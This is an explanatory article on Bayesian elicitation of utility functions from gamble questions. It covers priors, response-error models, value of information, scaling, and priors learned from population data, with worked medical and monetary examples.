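# Priors and Computational Cost in Bayesian Elicitation of Utility Functions from Gambles

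## What does Bayesian elicitation from gambles involve?

Bayesian elicitation of utility functions is a method in decision theory for learning what a person values, so that an adviser or a computer program can recommend a good decision. The person answers questions about gambles, such as whether they would rather have one thing for certain or take a chance on something better. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values the person might have, and revises it after each answer. The analyst doesn't expect the answers to settle the person's values completely, and stops asking once the recommendation is probably good enough.

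### Utilities and gambles

An outcome is anything that can result from a decision, such as a sum of money or a state of health. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. Most real decisions are gambles in this sense, so for a decision d

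EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s), summed over the outcomes s.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function u. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every choice the same, so analysts fix the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

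On this scale, the utility of any other outcome corresponds to a probability in a gamble. Suppose a person is indifferent between outcome s for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. The gamble has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(s) must also be 0.7.

In a standard gamble question, the analyst picks a threshold probability l and asks whether the person prefers outcome s for sure or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. Choosing s indicates that u(s) is above l. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical example, in which the person imagines living with a limiting health condition and is asked whether they would take a new drug that will cure it with a stated probability and otherwise cause a painless death.

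An analyst could instead ask for the exact probability at which the person becomes indifferent. In *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Toronto, Boutilier notes that people find it hard to name a precise number, and that a yes-or-no question at a fixed threshold is easier but only narrows u(s) to an interval.

### Why nobody asks about everything

The traditional procedure repeats the question for one outcome at different thresholds until the preference flips, then moves on to the next outcome. This works for a handful of outcomes but quickly becomes impractical with more. The standard illustration is prenatal testing, where a woman chooses between two diagnostic tests that carry different risks of miscarriage, or no test.

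An outcome in that problem combines the test (three possibilities), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (two), whether and how the pregnancy ends early (three), what the woman learns about the fetus (three) and whether she can have a later pregnancy (two). That makes 108 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, a paper first presented in 2000, reduced this to 66 by simplifying and by dropping the very unlikely cases. They also report that interviewers in this domain covered about 10 outcomes an hour. At that speed, 66 outcomes take more than six and a half hours, and all 108 take nearly eleven. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire, so a longer interview may well produce worse data.

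Clinicians have often avoided the problem by using one "universal" utility function for every patient, which led to the recommendation of prenatal testing for all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found this hard to defend because, in their model, the best choice depended heavily on each woman's attitude to having a child with Down's syndrome and to miscarriage.

Most of the missing detail about utilities does not matter. If an outcome is nearly impossible under every available decision, its utility has almost no effect on which decision is best. An analyst who can tell which utilities matter can leave the others vague.

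### Uncertain utility before and after 2000

Classical decision theory treats a person's utility function u as known and fixed. In the mid-1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced what they called adaptive utility, in which a person is unsure of their own preferences and learns about them from experience. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, illustrates the idea with a shopper choosing between an apple and a banana who has eaten many apples but never a banana. The shopper assigns probabilities to several possible utility functions and uses their weighted average to choose. For a single purchase, this gives the same choice as treating the average as the true utility function. The choice can differ if the shopper will be back tomorrow, because trying the banana today provides information that could improve later choices.

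In the computer science work that began in 2000, an adviser, rather than the decision maker, is uncertain about u and learns about it from questions instead of experience. Chajewska and Koller argued that an adviser can treat a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable like any other, and with Parr they built a procedure for choosing the questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) then added mistaken answers, a penalty for each question, and planning over whole sequences of questions.

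All of this assumes that the person has a settled utility function for the adviser to discover. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) call this assumption a methodological convenience and acknowledge research in behavioural economics suggesting that people construct some of their preferences while deciding.

### Learning from an answer

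Let P(u) be the prior. To learn from an answer r to a question q, the analyst also needs a response model, Pr(r | q, u): the probability of that answer from someone whose true utilities are u. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after the answer:

P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / ∫ Pr(r | q, v) · P(v) dv

The integral runs over all possible utility functions v and is there only to make the posterior add up to 1. Much of the computational difficulty comes from this integral.

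The simplest response model assumes that the person never makes mistakes. They pick s exactly when u(s) is at least l, so each answer eliminates the utility functions on one side of the threshold and rescales the probability of the rest. Chajewska and colleagues updated in this way. Under this model, one mistaken answer permanently eliminates the person's true utility function. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) notes that non-Bayesian methods run the same risk when they keep the set of all utility functions compatible with the answers.

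People sometimes make mistakes when choosing between gambles. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that consistency in risky choices averages about 75–85%. Boutilier accounts for mistakes by assuming a fixed probability of a wrong answer in each direction, which he set at 3% in his experiments. That looks optimistic. If mistakes occur independently at rate e, two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so agreement of 75–85% implies an error rate of roughly 8–15%.

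A fixed rate also treats every question as equally hard, although Chajewska and colleagues observe that answers are least reliable close to the point of indifference. The logit model, which Chen and Liu use, handles this. For a standard gamble question it becomes

Pr(yes | u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ · (u(s) − l)))

where "yes" means choosing s for sure, and μ is a consistency parameter. When u(s) equals l the answer is a coin toss. The further apart they are, the more reliable the answer, and a larger μ makes it more reliable at any given distance.

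### Recommending a decision under uncertainty

Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments. Treatment A leaves them in an intermediate health state s for certain. Treatment B restores full health, the best outcome, with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. B has expected utility 0.6 whatever the patient's preferences. A has expected utility u(s), which the analyst does not know.

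The natural rule is to average over the current distribution, and the formula for expected utility makes this easy. EU(d, u) is linear in u, since it only multiplies utilities by fixed probabilities and adds them up. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

EU(d, P) = ∫ EU(d, u) · P(u) du = Σ Pr(s | d) · E[u(s)]

The analyst can replace each unknown utility with its mean and treat that mean as the true value. If the mean of u(s) is above 0.6, the analyst recommends A, and otherwise B. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter for this purpose.

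The result of averaging over utility functions depends on how each function is scaled, a problem Boutilier (2003) examined starting from the axioms. Suppose the patient's u(s) is either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability. The mean is 0.55, and B wins. Multiplying the first utility function by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but the averages become 4.6 for A and 3.3 for B, so A wins. Scaling every candidate function from 0 to 1 removes this arbitrariness, but it treats the gap between the worst and best outcomes as equally large under all of them. Houlding explains that Boutilier's justification requires every candidate to have the same best and worst outcomes. Houlding considers this a strong assumption and offers a way to put the functions on a common scale without it.

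### The loop

With these pieces in place, the procedure of Chajewska and colleagues is a short cycle:

1. Find the best decision d* under the current distribution.
2. Work out the expected utility loss of recommending d*. If it is below a tolerance chosen in advance, recommend d* and stop.
3. Otherwise choose a question and ask it.
4. Update the distribution on the answer, and return to step 1.

The expected utility loss is the average shortfall of d* compared with the decision that would be best for this particular person:

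Loss(P) = E[ max over d of EU(d, u) − EU(d*, u) ]

Viappiani and Boutilier call the same quantity expected regret. The means are no longer enough to compute it because the maximum is taken inside the average, so the result depends on how widely u is spread and how often a different decision would be better.

For the choice of question, let MEU(P) be the expected utility of the best decision under distribution P, and let P_r be the distribution after answer r. The expected value of information of a question q is

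EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) · MEU(P_r) − MEU(P), summed over the possible answers r.

A question's EVOI is how much better off the person can expect to be if the analyst hears the answer before recommending. It is never negative, since the analyst could always ignore the answer, and it is zero whenever no answer would change the recommendation. Boutilier also gives each question a penalty for the effort of answering, so a question is worth asking only if its EVOI exceeds that penalty.

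This definition is myopic because it values each question as if it were the last one. Boutilier constructed a problem with seven decisions, one of them safe, in which no single answer would make another decision preferable to the safe one. Every question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and a myopic analyst recommends the safe decision immediately, even though a well-chosen series of questions would lead to a better one. Analysts mostly accept this limitation because valuing all possible sequences of questions is intractable in problems of realistic size.

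### A worked example

In the example of the two treatments, a uniform prior on u(s) makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The mean is 0.5, below B's 0.6, so the first recommendation is B. That would be a mistake for any patient with u(s) above 0.6. The expected utility loss under the prior is 0.08.

The analyst asks a standard gamble question at l = 0.6. If the patient answers without error, the answer is yes with probability 0.4. The posterior is then uniform between 0.6 and 1 with mean 0.8, and the recommendation switches to A. If the patient says no, the posterior is uniform between 0 and 0.6 with mean 0.3, and the recommendation stays at B. The expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68. Before the question it was 0.6, so the EVOI is 0.08, and the question removes the entire expected loss.

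If the patient has a 3% chance of answering wrongly, a yes can be a correct answer with u(s) above 0.6 (0.4 × 0.97 = 0.388) or a wrong answer with u(s) below it (0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018), for a total probability of 0.406. After a yes, the probability that u(s) is above 0.6 is 0.388 / 0.406, or about 96%, and the posterior mean is 0.778 instead of 0.8. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with a 12% error rate, near the middle of the range that the consistency figures imply.

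| Error rate | Mean of u(s) after yes | Mean of u(s) after no | EVOI | Expected loss after the answer (average over yes and no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.778 | 0.310 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| 12% | 0.715 | 0.342 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

At an error rate of 3%, the errors barely matter. At 12%, they reduce the question's value by about two fifths, and whether one question is enough depends on the answer. After a "no", the expected loss is about 0.017, so an analyst with a tolerance of 0.02 can stop and recommend B. After a "yes", it is about 0.051, so the same analyst has to ask another question.

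A question's value also depends on its threshold. Without errors, a question at l = 0.5 is the most informative about u(s) because it splits the prior in half, but its EVOI is 0.075, slightly less than at 0.6. A question at l = 0.1 has an EVOI of zero because even a yes raises the mean only to 0.55, and the recommendation remains B.

### Where the prior enters

The prior affects the recommendation partly through the means. If the analyst replaces the uniform prior on 0 to 1 with a uniform prior on 0.5 to 1, the mean of u(s) becomes 0.75, and the analyst starts by recommending A. The prior still matters after the first answer. An error-free yes at l = 0.6 shows only that u(s) is above 0.6. The mean of 0.8 comes from the prior's assumption that all values between 0.6 and 1 are equally likely.

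The prior also affects which question to ask next. The question at l = 0.6 has an EVOI of 0.08 under the original prior but only 0.01 under the one that starts at 0.5. If a question about another outcome had an EVOI of 0.05, the analyst with the original prior would ask about s first, while the analyst with the other prior would start with the other outcome.

Finally, the prior affects when the analyst stops asking questions. A third analyst has a prior that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.5, as in the worked example, and the recommendation is again B. But this analyst sees no chance that A is better, so they compute an expected loss of zero and stop without asking anything. The analyst in the worked example makes the same recommendation but judges that they don't yet know enough to stop.

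These effects can be large in a problem with many outcomes because the method uses few questions, which is also why it is attractive. In the prenatal problem, Chajewska and colleagues needed between 2.3 and 9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age and the tolerance. The prior in those tests treated the utilities of different outcomes as independent, so an answer about one outcome carried no information about the others. The final recommendation was therefore still based on the prior mean utility for most of the outcomes in the model.

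## Is there a neutral prior over utility functions?

If a recommendation rests mostly on prior means, as in the prenatal problem, an analyst who knows nothing about the person would like a neutral prior, but no prior is neutral under every way of describing a utility function. The usual candidate is a flat (or uniform) prior, which gives equal probability to equal ranges of the unknown quantity. Survey designers use such priors, and DOSE, an adaptive survey of risk preferences, starts from one. But a utility function can be described by many different quantities, and a prior that is flat in one is usually uneven in others. The best an analyst can do is pick a default and know what it assumes.

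### Flat in which quantity?

Suppose the outcomes range from $0 to $100, and the analyst assumes a power utility function, u(x) = (x/100)^ρ. A person with a risk parameter ρ of 1 is risk-neutral, a person with a lower ρ is risk-averse, and a person with a higher ρ is risk-seeking. The analyst gives ρ a uniform prior from 0.2 to 1.7.

Another analyst finds ρ too abstract and thinks about a 50–50 gamble for $100 or nothing. What sure sum c would the person find equally good? The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so (c/100)^ρ = 0.5, which gives

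c = 100 × 0.5^(1/ρ)

As ρ rises from 0.2 to 1.7, the gamble's worth, c, rises from about $3 to about $67. Each value of ρ matches exactly one value of c, so the two analysts are considering the same set of utility functions. The second analyst puts a uniform prior on c over that dollar range.

The gamble is worth less than $25 to anyone with ρ below 0.5. The first analyst gives this a probability of 0.3/1.5, or 20%, and the second gives it (25 − 3.1)/(66.5 − 3.1), or about 35%. They disagree because equal steps in ρ are not equal steps in c. Converting a density over ρ to a density over c multiplies it by |dρ/dc|, so the first analyst gives a one-dollar interval near $60 more than three times the probability of a one-dollar interval near $10.

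The gap is large enough to change a recommendation. Suppose the person must choose between $25 for sure and a 36% chance of $100. The mean of u($25) is about 0.32 under the first prior and 0.41 under the second. The first analyst therefore recommends the gamble and the second recommends the $25, even though both could say they had assumed nothing about the person.

### Which outcomes are on the list?

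An analyst can avoid parameters by putting a flat prior directly on the utilities and requiring only that they respect a ranking, such as more money being better. Ha and co-authors (2001) proposed a similar approach to measure how far apart two people's partly known preferences are. Their algorithm samples almost uniformly from the utility functions that fit what the analyst knows about each person.

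Here the prior depends on which outcomes the analyst lists. If $50 is the only outcome between $0 and $100, u($50) is uniform between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.289. If the analyst adds $25 and $75, u($50) becomes the median of three uniform draws, and its standard deviation falls to 0.224. If the analyst lists every whole dollar, it falls to 0.050. The mean stays at 0.5, so an analyst who lists every dollar starts out nearly certain that the person is close to risk neutral, just because the list is long.

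An uneven list of outcomes also shifts the prior mean. If $50 is the only middle outcome, the mean of u($50) is 1/2. If the middle outcomes are $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, u($50) is the largest of five uniform draws, and its mean is 5/6. An analyst choosing between $50 for sure and a 70% chance of $100 would therefore recommend the gamble with the first list and the $50 with the second, even though neither option can pay any of the four added sums.

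The remedy is to work with the increments, the amounts by which utility rises from one outcome to the next. They are never negative and they add up to 1. The standard distribution for such quantities is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a weight αᵢ for each increment Δᵢ and a density proportional to

Δ₁^(α₁ − 1) × Δ₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × Δₙ^(αₙ − 1)

Under this distribution, merging neighbouring increments adds their weights. The flat prior over ranked utilities gives every increment a weight of 1, so each new outcome raises the total weight by 1, which reduces the spread.

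The analyst can instead make each weight proportional to the length of its interval, αᵢ = A × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)/100, so that the weights always total A. With A = 2 and $50 as the only intermediate amount, the two weights are 1 and 1. Adding $25 and $75 gives four weights of 0.5, which sum to 1 on each side of $50, so the standard deviation of u($50) is 0.289 in both cases.

This prior no longer depends on the list, but it still depends on the analyst's choices. Its mean is a straight line, so the analyst expects risk neutrality on average, and A sets how strongly the prior favors that expectation. An analyst who expects risk aversion can replace the interval lengths with the increments of a curved utility function. When A is small and the list is long, most individuals drawn from the prior are implausible, because they are indifferent to nearly every extra dollar and care enormously about a few.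 Using lengths also brings back the first problem, because intervals that are equal in dollars are unequal in log dollars, and some outcomes, such as states of health, have no lengths to use.

### Putting utility functions on a common scale

Even two analysts with the same prior can disagree, because averaging over utility functions requires a common scale. In the example of the two treatments, multiplying one candidate's utilities by ten left its preferences unchanged but switched the recommendation from B to A.

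In his 2002 paper, Boutilier dealt with this in a footnote, suggesting that a "disquieted reader" could think of utility as expected monetary value. In 2003, he returned to the problem and asked when the average over candidate functions, which he called "expected expected utility", leads to sensible decisions.

Houlding requires all candidates to share a best and a worst outcome, scaled alike, and calls this extremum equivalence. In the justification, a decision is a two-stage gamble in which chance selects first the utility function and then the outcome. If u(s) is 0.7 under one candidate, then under that candidate s is as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. When all candidates share these extremes, the analyst can make this substitution under each of them, and the whole decision reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the mean E[u(s)].

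Houlding applies the condition to three logarithmic utility functions, log(x + θ) with θ equal to 10, 20 or 30, for outcomes from 0 to 100. Before scaling, the first function rises by 2.40 over that range and the third by 1.47. A plain average would therefore give the most risk-averse function about 1.6 times the influence of the least risk-averse one. Scaling each function to run from 0 to 1 removes that difference.

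Extremum equivalence doesn't tell the analyst which extremes to use, and the choice can change the recommendation. Suppose a person's utility is equally likely to be √x or x, and they can have $36 for sure or a 50% chance of $100. If both functions are scaled to run from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100, the sure $36 has a utility of 0.6 under the first and 0.36 under the second. Its average is 0.48, so the analyst recommends the gamble, which averages 0.5. If the analyst adds an outcome of $10,000, which neither option can produce, and rescales, the sure $36 averages 0.0318 and the gamble 0.0275, so the recommendation switches to the $36. Both versions satisfy extremum equivalence. The recommendation changes because rescaling divides √x by 10 and x by 100, which gives √x, the more cautious candidate, ten times as much relative influence.

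Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, calls the two fixed outcomes anchor points and requires a person's utilities to be the same whichever anchor points the analyst uses to elicit them. A single utility function can meet this requirement because rescaling it changes no preference, but an average of several functions generally can't.

Extremum equivalence also fails when the best outcome differs between candidate utility functions. If the only outcomes are an apple and a banana and the shopper might prefer either, no outcome is best under both hypotheses. Houlding proposes comparing pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a hypothesis about the person's preferences. The best pair gets a utility of 1, the worst gets 0, and gambles between these two determine the rest.

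In his medical example, a patient may care only about recovery time, or equally about recovery time and side effects. The first hypothesis contains both the best and the worst pair, so its utilities run from 0 to 1. The patient assigns utilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to the best and worst results under the second hypothesis. Its utilities therefore span 0.5, and its preferences count half as much as they would under Boutilier's scaling.

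To supply those numbers, the patient has to compare having one set of preferences with having another, although nobody can choose which preferences to have. Houlding acknowledges that the task becomes difficult or even impossible when there are many hypotheses. It is harder still in Bayesian elicitation, where the adviser is the one who is uncertain. A patient who knows their own preferences has no special insight into how strongly they would feel if they had different ones.

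The scale stops affecting the recommendation once all the remaining candidate utility functions rank the same decision highest. A short interview may end before then, in which case the recommendation depends partly on which outcomes were chosen as the extremes.

### Maximum entropy

Several researchers have proposed defaults that rest on a principle. Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, starts from an analogy with probability. A utility function that rises from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, and its slope u′(x), the utility density, has the same form as a probability density. The entropy of this density,

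−∫ u′(x) ln u′(x) dx

is highest when utility rises evenly. Abbas's rule is to choose the function with the highest entropy among those that fit what the analyst knows about the person.

If the analyst knows only the two endpoints, the rule gives a straight line, which means risk neutrality. If they also know a few points in between, it joins the points with straight lines. Other kinds of information produce curves. For example, fixing the average of x under the utility density gives an exponential utility function. Abbas reports that the family of functions the rule can produce includes the most commonly used ones.

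The maximum entropy rule produces a single utility function, but a prior has to cover many. An analyst who treated that function as known would compute an expected loss of zero and never ask a question. The function could still serve as the mean of a prior, for instance by setting the Dirichlet weights. It also depends on the units used for money. For sums from $1 to $100, the rule gives u($10) = 0.09 when applied in dollars and 0.5 when applied in log dollars.

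Abbas also used entropy to choose questions. The scheme starts from a uniform distribution over the ranked utilities and tries to determine them with as few yes-or-no questions as possible. As described above, this distribution has the weakness of changing with the list of outcomes. Learning the utilities with few questions is also a different aim from making a good decision. In the two-treatment example, the question at l = 0.5 was the most informative about the patient's utility, but the one at l = 0.6 was more useful for choosing a treatment.

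### Gaussian processes and reference priors

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, use one to estimate a whole utility curve from a few assessed points. They write u(x) = m(x) + z(x), where m is a mean curve with unknown coefficients and z is a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance σ². For two sums a distance d apart, the correlation between the values of z is

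c(d) = (1 + √5·d/γ + 5d²/(3γ²)) · exp(−√5·d/γ)

The range γ controls how far along the curve information about one point affects estimates of others. The correlation between two points is 0.52 when they are γ apart and 0.14 when they are 2γ apart.

The model still needs a prior for the coefficients, σ² and γ. Gu and colleagues use a reference prior, which is a prior derived from the model by a formal rule. Here it is proportional to √|I(γ)| / σ², where I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the parameters. The square root of the matrix's determinant changes between parametrisations exactly as a probability density does, so an analyst gets the same prior whether they work with γ or 1/γ. For these parameters, this solves the problem the two analysts had with ρ and c. The analyst still has to choose the mean curve and the smoothness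 of the process.

This prior has two drawbacks in an interview. The matrix depends on which sums the analyst asks about, so adding a question changes the prior. The prior also doesn't integrate to 1, so the analyst has no usable distribution until they have some assessments and can't compute the EVOI of the first question. Neither drawback matters much for Gu and colleagues, who fit a curve to answers they already have.

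In their simulations, the true utility function was a power or exponential curve over sums from $0 to $100,000. They gave the method four or seven exact points on this function and deliberately chose an unsuitable mean curve for the Gaussian process. The table converts some of their mean squared errors into root mean squared errors, which are typical errors on the 0-to-1 utility scale. The last column gives the error when an analyst fits an exponential curve to the power function, or the reverse.

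| True utility function | Points | Gaussian process | Linear interpolation | Wrong parametric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, exponent 0.7 | 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0068 | 0.024 |
| Power, exponent 0.7 | 7 | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.024 |
| Exponential, parameter 2 | 4 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Exponential, parameter 2 | 7 | 0.0002 | 0.0044 | 0.046 |

The Gaussian process had the lowest error in most cases, often by a wide margin. With four points, it had a higher error than linear interpolation on two of the exponential curves, one of which is in the table. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the unsuitable mean curve, and the disadvantage disappeared with seven points. So the analyst's choice of mean mattered most when there were fewest answers, and Bayesian elicitation aims to work with few answers. The test also favoured the Gaussian process because the true curves were smooth, as the model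 assumes, and the method received exact utilities, which people find hard to give.

The case for the reference prior is mainly practical. *GaSPing for Utility* (Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian, 2020) argues that routine methods such as maximum likelihood become unstable and predict badly with few assessed points, while the reference prior helps keep the estimate of γ reasonable.

Joining the points with straight lines also assumes a prior. Gu and colleagues show that linear interpolation gives the posterior mean under a Wiener process, a Gaussian process whose increments are independent. Curves drawn from this process are so jagged that they have no slope anywhere, so an analyst can't use them to measure risk aversion, which depends on the first and second derivatives of u. In an illustration with 12 points on a wavy curve, the 95% intervals around the interpolated line contained far less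 than 95% of the true curve.

### More is better, and risk aversion

A Gaussian process prior doesn't require utility to rise with money, so some of the curves drawn from it slope downwards. An analyst can add that requirement as a constraint. Few people would object to it for sums of money, but for states of health there may be no ranking that everyone shares. Singpurwalla points out that people questioned in the conventional way may state a lower utility for a better outcome. If the prior excludes functions that ever decrease, the analyst has to treat those answers as mistakes and use a response model that allows for them.

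Risk aversion is a stronger constraint. It requires each extra dollar to add less utility than the one before, so u($50) must be at least 0.5. If the prior is flat over the utilities that satisfy this constraint and $50 is the only middle outcome, the mean of u($50) is 0.75. Adding $25 and $75 as outcomes raises the mean to 0.79. Including every whole dollar raises it to 0.84, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. An analyst who combines risk aversion with a flat prior over the utilities of every whole dollar is therefore almost certain, before asking any questions, that a 50–50 gamble for $100 is worth about $19 to the person.

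The constraint also gives zero probability to the utility functions of people who don't fit it. Singpurwalla allows for S-shaped utility functions, which are risk-seeking at the low end and risk-averse at the high end. A more careful analyst would put most of the probability on risk-averse functions and leave some for the others. No formal rule supplies the right proportions, but other people's answers might. Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating the prior from databases of utility functions that medical centres had already collected.

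## Can a prior be learned from other people?

An analyst can estimate a prior from earlier people's answers. If the next person comes from a similar population, this prior usually makes the estimates of their utilities more accurate, especially when they have answered only a few questions. It can make the estimates less accurate for people with unusual preferences.

### Shrinkage towards the group

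In the example of the two treatments, treatment A leaves the patient in health state s for certain, and treatment B has an expected utility of 0.6. Suppose that u(s) varies among patients as a Gaussian with a mean m of 0.75 and a standard deviation τ of 0.1. A new patient states the probability at which they are indifferent, and these statements contain random errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. If n statements average y, the posterior mean is

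E[u(s)] = w·y + (1 − w)·m, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The estimate lies between the value implied by the patient's own answers and the group mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. Shrinkage is stronger when people are more alike and their answers are noisier. In the table, "typical error" means the root mean squared error over the whole population.

| Number of answers | Weight w on the answers | Typical error, answers alone | Typical error, with the prior | Estimate if the answers average 0.45 |
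|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.089 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.51 |

With one answer, the prior cuts the typical error by more than half. With 16, it makes little difference.

The last column shows an atypical patient whose true u(s) is 0.45, three standard deviations below the mean, and who would be better off with B. Even if their answers average exactly 0.45, the analyst recommends A after each of the first three, sees a tie after the fourth and switches to B only after the fifth. With a single answer, the prior raises the typical error for this patient from 0.20 to 0.24. The prior increases this error only for people more than about 2.45 standard deviations from the mean, roughly 1 in 70 if the distribution is Gaussian.

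### A mixture of types

A single Gaussian poorly describes a population that contains distinct groups. Suppose that 10% of patients belong to a group whose u(s) averages 0.45, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest to the group that averages 0.75. Two answers that average 0.45 raise the probability that the patient belongs to the smaller group from 10% to 33%. The posterior mean is then 0.58, and the analyst recommends B three answers earlier than with the single Gaussian.

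Chajewska and Koller estimated a mixture of this kind for whole utility functions. The number of unknowns is a serious obstacle, since a Gaussian over the 66 outcomes of the prenatal problem has 2,211 variances and covariances. They reduced it by writing the utility function as a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few attributes of the outcome:

u(x) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

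If each of the five attributes in the prenatal problem (such as the choice of test) contributed separately to utility, nine numbers would determine the utilities of all 108 possible outcomes. If the effect of losing the pregnancy could depend on Down's status and on the chance of a later pregnancy, 13 would be needed.

These numbers are the weights of the utility function. In the model, each woman belongs to one of several types, and each type has its own decomposition and its own Gaussian distribution over the weights. A woman's stated utilities are the ones her weights imply, plus random noise. The database contains only the stated utilities, so the types and the weights both have to be inferred. Chajewska and Koller used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden quantities and re-estimating the model:

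1. Start with a guess at each type's share of the population and at the mean and covariance of its weights.
2. For each woman and each type, work out how probable it is that she belongs to that type, and what her weights would then be, given her answers.
3. Re-estimate the shares, means and covariances, counting each woman towards each type in proportion to that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

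This procedure needs a prior of its own. Thirteen weights have 91 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from a few dozen women. Chajewska and Koller therefore put a Normal-Wishart distribution, the standard conjugate prior for the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, on each type. Its effect on the estimated mean is like adding imaginary women to the data. If the analyst adds five to a type with 17 real women, the real women determine 17/22, or 77%, of the estimate. A prior learned from a small database therefore still depends partly on the analyst's assumptions.

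The data came from a study at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, where researchers recruited women at a counselling session before they had decided which test, if any, to have. Of the 70 participants, 51 completed an interview about 22 outcomes, and Chajewska and Koller treated the utilities of the other outcomes as missing. They compared models with one, two and three types and searched for the best decomposition within each type. Models with several types scored much higher than models with one, and the best models had three. Letting the types have different decompositions improved the score further.

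Their own simulations suggest caution about those decompositions. They generated data with three attributes, 12 outcomes and a known structure, and counted how many people the method needed to recover it:

- With one type and fully separate attributes, it needed at most two people.
- With one type and a partial decomposition, it needed 100 to 750.
- With one type and no decomposition at all, it needed 200 to 500.
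- With two types, 1,000 to 5,000 people were enough to find either the right structure or one that differed by a single attribute in one of the smaller functions.

With two types and only 10 to 100 people, the method always found one type with fully separate attributes and one with no decomposition, whatever the true structure was. The prenatal database had only 51 women, and the problem was more complicated. The apparent difference in decomposition between types could therefore be an artefact of the small sample. Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that they can't treat these models as the true structure of the population.

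A prior can still improve estimates when the number of types is uncertain. For someone with stated utilities u, the most probable weights w within a type minimise

‖Aw − u‖² / σ² + (w − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − m)

where A converts weights into utilities, σ² is the noise variance, and m and Σ are the type's mean and covariance. The first term measures the misfit to the person's answers, and the second is the multivariate version of shrinkage. Ordinary least squares uses only the first. In simulations with one and with two types, including the second term gave a lower error, which also fell faster. This was a favourable test, because Chajewska and Koller gave the method the structure that had generated the data.

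They also proposed using the learned distribution to spot people with atypical utilities, so that the interviewer can ask them a few more questions in case of a mistake. This would help the patient at 0.45, who needs more answers than most before the recommendation is right.

### The prior depends on how the utilities were measured

The women in the prenatal study gave each utility twice, once by standard gamble and once on a visual analogue scale, where a person marks how good an outcome is on a line from worst to best. The two methods produce very different utilities, so Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as two databases and learned a model from each.

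The same 51 women therefore supply two priors. If state s averaged 0.75 in standard gambles and 0.55 on the line, an analyst would start by recommending treatment A under the first prior and treatment B under the second. Marking a line involves no risk, so the standard gamble database is the natural choice for predicting decisions between gambles. But medical centres may not have one, and a larger database of line ratings would give the analyst misplaced confidence.

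Inconsistent answers are another difficulty. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2001) uses data from an earlier experiment in which students valued 42 gambles over years of survival. Even after four answers to each question were averaged, only 3 of the 38 students gave answers that fit any utility function under which a longer life is at least as good as a shorter one. A population model therefore has to include response errors, or it will have almost no data to learn from.

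Ha and colleagues suggest using such records more simply, by finding the earlier person whose known preferences are closest to the new person's and starting from that earlier person's preferences. This method doesn't require Gaussian types, and the records can consist of comparisons instead of numerical utilities. However, like the maximum entropy rule, it produces a single utility function, so the analyst can't tell from the result when to stop asking questions.

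### Hierarchical priors for attitudes to risk

When the outcomes are sums of money, a few parameters can describe the whole utility function, and learning a prior becomes much easier. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, did this for prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose between gambles. Each person has a risk parameter ρ, a loss parameter λ and a third parameter, α, for the distortion of probabilities. The person treats a probability p as if it were

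π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

With α = 1 there is no distortion. With α = 0.6, a 5% chance counts as if it were about 14%.

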